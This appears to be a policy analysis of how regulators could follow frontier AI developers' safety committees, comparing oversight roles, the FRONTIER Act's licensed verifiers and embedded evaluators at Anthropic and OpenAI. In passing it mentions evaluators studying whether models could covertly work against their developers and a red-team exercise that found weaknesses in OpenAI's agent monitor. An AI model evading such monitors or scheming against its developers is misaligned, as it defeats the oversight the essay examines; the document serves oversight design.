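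The US testing centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year for all its work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that this was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the time, the centre had no permanent head, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

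A regulator in this condition would struggle to keep the same two officials attending a committee for a year, and would lack some of the methods it needs to check what the committee heard. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that looks only at the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way, and a high pass rate might impress an official who does not know this.

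The centre's informal reporting line to the White House, which two former officials described to the Associated Press, also puts its independence in doubt. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. An official who reported a safety committee's doubts about a model through that channel could not be sure whether the White House would treat them as a warning or as an obstacle to American leadership in AI.

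OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may be sensible policy, but a regulator that relies on the companies for access and on their lobbying for its budget will hesitate to offend them.

Few other authorities have both expertise and legal power. The UK's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISSI but no power to compel a developer. The European Commission has strong powers, but it had only about 40 people working on AI safety before those powers took effect. In California, developers send their safety reports to a disaster-response agency.

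New York's new office could recruit specialists before the RAISE Act takes effect, and its parent department has long experience examining banks. The office would still need people whom senior engineers and directors on a committee would take seriously. Some Dutch bankers complained that DNB had sent observers young enough to be the directors' children. Vanity may partly explain the complaint, but an official who cannot follow a discussion of test results will not know what to ask before the committee votes.

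## What roles could a statute create, and how do they compare?

A legislature that wants a regulator to follow a developer's safety decisions from the inside can choose among at least seven roles. They range from an official who only reads a committee's reports to a director, chosen or approved by the government, who votes on the decisions. The more intrusive roles do not always give the regulator more information, because an inspector who works beside the engineers may hear about a failed test weeks before any director does.

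### Seven designs

The lightest option is to require the committee to report to the regulator. British nuclear operators already send their regulator a full record within 14 days of each safety committee meeting. An AI statute could shorten this to two days and require the company to send the papers before the meeting and to warn the regulator before an executive overrides the committee. The company would still write everything the regulator read, so the committee's members should approve the record, and anyone who disagrees should be able to attach a note.

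Regular private meetings would let the regulator hear from committee members without executives present. This is easy to arrange with independent directors. In a management safety group every member is an employee, so the statute should at least exclude the executives who can overrule the group and protect members from dismissal for what they say. It should also release them from any duty to withhold confidential company information from the regulator. California's meetings with OpenAI are close to this, but the quarterly ones are with senior members of the company.

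Attendance on notice would let an official hear one particular decision, such as whether to release a model at the critical threshold, but not attend for the rest of the year. A standing non-voting observer could attend every meeting and compare one decision with the next.

A resident inspector would work at the company, talk to staff, inspect internal systems and attend committee meetings that seemed important. If the developer had several sites, being able to log in to its systems might help the inspector more than having a desk at one site.

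An independent verifier is a private organisation that the state licenses to assess a developer. In this design, it would attend the committee and report to the regulator, and it could pay salaries that a government cannot match. But hiring a private body would not avoid the constitutional limits on searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

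A public-interest director would have a vote. The government could appoint the director or, as American defence agencies do, only approve the company's candidate. Either way, the director would normally owe duties to the company, including confidentiality, and so might be a poor source of information unless the statute allowed reports to the regulator. If a release went badly, the government might also have to investigate a decision that its own appointee had supported.

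| Role | How early the regulator learns of a problem | Legal exposure | Effect on candour | Independence | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee reports | Days after the decision, or before it if papers are due early | Low | Small, though authors may write defensively | The company controls the account | A few people for all developers |
| Private meetings with the committee | At the next meeting | Low; members might reveal legal advice by mistake | Helps members who disagree with executives | Good if members are independent of management | A few people for all developers |
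| Attendance on notice | While the committee is deciding | Moderate; needs prior review and a privilege clause | Some caution at that meeting | High, because contact is occasional | One or two specialists per developer, part-time |
| Standing observer | While the committee is deciding | High in the United States without a licence | Caution may fade, or the real discussion may move | Weakens with familiarity | One or two specialists per developer, with support |
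| Resident inspector | Often before the committee does | High in the United States without a licence | Some staff will confide, others will avoid the inspector | Most exposed to capture | A team per developer |
| Independent verifier | During its work, if it must report promptly | Moderate; the limits on searches and the risk to privilege remain | Less fear of prosecution, but the state still reads the report | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Few officials, many private specialists |
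| Public-interest director | When the board does, if the director may pass it on | High; cuts across company law and the director's duties | Other directors may talk beforehand | Divided loyalties | One director per developer, with support |

These entries are judgments, since nobody has tried most of the roles on an AI developer. The choice of role may depend more on the regulator's staffing than on the law. A regulator with ten specialists and five developers to watch could send someone to every critical release meeting but could not keep a resident team at any of them.

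### Consent, statute or licence

A developer could agree to any of these roles without a statute. Zico Kolter already observes the board of OpenAI's main company, and Anthropic's trust already chooses directors. Reports, private meetings and outside evaluation are the easiest to arrange, because a company can try them for a few months. But an agreement binds only the company that signs it, and it probably cannot preserve privilege in American courts.

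A regulator needs a statute to attend meetings over a company's objection or to make a private verifier report to the state. Only a statute can make it a crime for an official to leak committee discussions. The standing observer, the resident inspector and the public-interest director would work best if developers also needed a licence, because their access is continuous and, in the United States, a licence gives the government a stronger defence against claims about searches and property rights and more leverage over a company that refuses access.

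### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would make independent verifiers the government's main source of information about the largest developers. A developer would have to hire one if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers.

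Under section 5, the verifier continuously assesses whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Test scores alone cannot show this, so how the safety committee weighed the two is relevant. Section 5(e) entitles the verifier to timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to any other information it reasonably needs. This would normally cover the committee's minutes and an interview with its chair. But the section has no clause on legal privilege, so a developer that handed over its lawyers' advice would risk losing privilege over it.

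Section 5 does not mention meetings. A verifier could argue that it cannot assess governance "practices" without watching the committee at work, and the company would reply that access to people and records does not include a right to listen to discussions. The verifier would have some leverage without going to court, because its report must describe any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for assessments and could try to include committee observation among them. A company might challenge that rule as exceeding section 5(e).

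The verifier must report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These last two deadlines start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so neither limits how long it can take to reach one.

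Federal officials could also use section 5 to obtain the committee's papers. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which would include the minutes if the verifier had relied on them and kept a copy. The text is less clear about the separate yearly compliance audit, which also covers smaller developers. Under one clause, officials can get a redacted audit report on request, but under another, a developer must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

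Because the developer hires the verifier, a verifier that wants to keep the work has a reason to avoid raising objections. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and requires the Under Secretary to make rules for revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it has good reason to put its doubts in writing. But the bill shields it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

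In the running example, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment before the release meeting, but section 5 does not require the developer to wait for the result before releasing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the release under section 8 if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to decide without any official having heard the committee's discussion.

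The summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or independent verification duties for catastrophic AI risk. A state law that put an observer on a safety committee could well fall under that ban. It would have a better chance of surviving under the version that Trahan was preparing after the elections, which would displace only weaker state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Trahan, a Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By the start of December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to a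 Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have only 56 senators, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump opposes AI regulation, and the Democrats do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

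### Charters, Anthropic's draft and academic proposals

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would go much further. She released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 as a framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. Smaller companies would get theirs from a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Boards would have seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

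The three seats resemble the public-interest director, but a union representative's vote gives the regulator no information. Their value to the regulator would depend largely on who chose these directors and whether they could repeat what they heard. The charter might give the regulator more, because the government could make access a condition of granting it. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so a regulator could ask for the committee's minutes before approving one. The Democratic victories may help Jayapal find support, but she still has to produce a text that defines "AI company". A rule that sends individual companies to Congress for approval would also be slow at best.

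Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which also relies on outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order first. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers could pay the evaluators. Much the same concern applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

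Sections 4 and 5 of the FRONTIER Act do not require a developer to have a safety committee, so Fan and Nguyen's proposal for a mandatory board-level one would fill a gap. The legal scholar Peter Wills has argued for continuous supervision of frontier developers, similar to bank supervision. That approach would suit a resident inspector better than a visitor.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

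Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators on 12 September 2026 without waiting for a statute, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need the company's approval to publish.

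The six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. A bank examiner works for the state, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs comments that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Krell sells security services, but the team is certainly small compared with the OCC's at JPMorgan.

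In a separate investigation from August to October 2026, METR used staff interviews and results from unreleased models to study how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could hardly have established this, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A regulator bound to secrecy could have read the missing evidence and checked METR's reasoning without disclosing those details.

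The report also led to a disagreement of the kind a safety committee has to settle. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read it as showing that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Her opinion has no legal effect, but a licensed verifier that reached such a conclusion might have to tell the government within seven days under the FRONTIER Act.

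OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with its four assessors are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The newsletter writer thezvi, who sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

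Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, reporting that OpenAI will select the staff whom Apollo can speak to and in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers should allow private staff interviews. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

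Evaluators can find technical faults even in short visits. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that evaluators will attend the meeting where it decides on a release. A statute could turn these evaluators into the kind of verifier described above by letting them attend that meeting, requiring them to report to the regulator, and stopping the company from choosing whom they interview.

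### A clause for attendance on notice

Attendance on notice needs the most careful drafting, because the official arrives while the board or committee is still deciding. The outline below assumes a regulator with ordinary powers to demand documents and interview people. In the United States, making the official's access a condition of registering a dangerous model would be safer.

| Element | Draft term | Purpose |
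|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer must tell the regulator within two days if tests put a model at the highest level in its framework. The regulator may then attend the meeting that decides on release, whatever body holds it. The regulator may also act if it has other reasonable grounds to think the model is that dangerous. | Ties attendance to a specific danger and prevents evasion by renaming the committee |
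| Notice | At least five days, in writing, naming the meeting, the official and the reasons. The committee may meet sooner to stop or restrict a model, but not to release it. | Gives the company time to object without delaying a safety measure |
| Papers | Two working days before the meeting, with staff objections and any draft from which someone cut a serious warning | Lets the official follow the discussion and notice what is missing |
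| Right to speak | The official may ask factual questions and correct factual errors, but may not advise. | Clears up ambiguity without steering the decision |
| Privileged sessions | The official leaves for legal advice. Members may not vote in that session and must record its subject and length. Anything the official hears or reads keeps its privilege against everyone else. | Protects legal advice and makes it harder to hide test results behind a lawyer |
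| Confidentiality | Leaking is an offence. Public-records laws do not apply to the notes. Officials share them only in writing, except to warn people in immediate danger. | Protects trade secrets, share prices and vulnerable systems |
| No vote | The official does not vote, count towards the quorum or sign the minutes. | Leaves responsibility with the committee |
| No implied approval | Silence is not consent, and the company may not mention the visit when it promotes the model. | Protects later enforcement and avoids misleading the public |
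| Court review | The company may go to a judge within two days of the notice and faces no penalty before the ruling. If the ruling comes too late, the company records the discussion and keeps the recording sealed. | Meets the requirement of review before compliance |
| Rotation | No official covers the same developer for more than three years or joins any developer within a year of leaving. | Reduces the risk of capture |
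| Expiry | Each notice covers one meeting and its adjournments. The power lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. | Stops the power from turning into a permanent seat |

The trigger is the weakest part. If attendance depends on the company's own test result, its staff have a reason to find that the model falls just short of the threshold. The regulator's alternative ground is meant to address that case, and a warning from a verifier or an employee could supply the evidence.

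The clause also needs a sanction that takes effect before the model is released, and a fine would come months later. A better sanction would be that a release decision has no effect if the committee unlawfully kept the official out. The committee would then have to meet again before the model could go on sale.

Suppose the developer in the running example gets its test result on a Monday and reports it on Tuesday. The committee plans to meet on Thursday of the following week. The regulator serves its notice on Wednesday, and on Friday the company asks a judge to exclude the official from any discussion of the launch date and to let the company withhold an annex on software flaws. The following Monday, the judge rules that the official may hear arguments about timing that members make before they vote, but may read the annex only at the company's offices.

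The committee's papers include a note in which one evaluator argues that the test understated what the model can do, but the summary for members leaves this out. At the meeting, the official asks whether everyone has seen the note. Two members have not, and the chair adjourns for another test. If the committee had approved the release anyway, the official could only have reported the decision, and the regulator would have needed some other power to delay the release.

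### Would reports and interviews be enough?

The invented meeting makes the clause look more useful than it is. A regulator that had received the same papers under a duty to report could have emailed the chair the same question on Wednesday, and would probably have got the same adjournment.

That is the best reason to stop at reports and interviews. If the law requires the meeting papers before the decision, a full record soon afterwards, and private interviews with the chair and the evaluators, the regulator will learn most of what an official in the room would learn. A small team can do this for every developer, members can argue without an official watching them, and the legal risks are much lower. Attendance would also have made little difference to the agents' message board at OpenAI, which the engineers had not recognised as a warning, or to Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had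 found many problems and needed to act on them.

The first argument for going beyond a reporting duty is that such a duty lets the people whose judgment is in question decide which objections to write down. A regulator can ask about an omission only if it suspects one, and by the time of the interview the chair has had time to prepare an answer. If California's disputed allegations about OpenAI's answers are right, subpoenas may not bring out what is missing either. The regulator may also find the gap in the minutes only after the company has published a model's weights, which cannot be recalled. Developers will also find it harder to argue that no outsider could sit in on such a discussion now that Anthropic has given six outsiders desks and access to its internal systems.

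A statute could require reports and interviews from all large developers, but have regulators attend meetings only for models at the highest risk level or at companies whose earlier reports left out something important. A company could then avoid most visits by reporting honestly.
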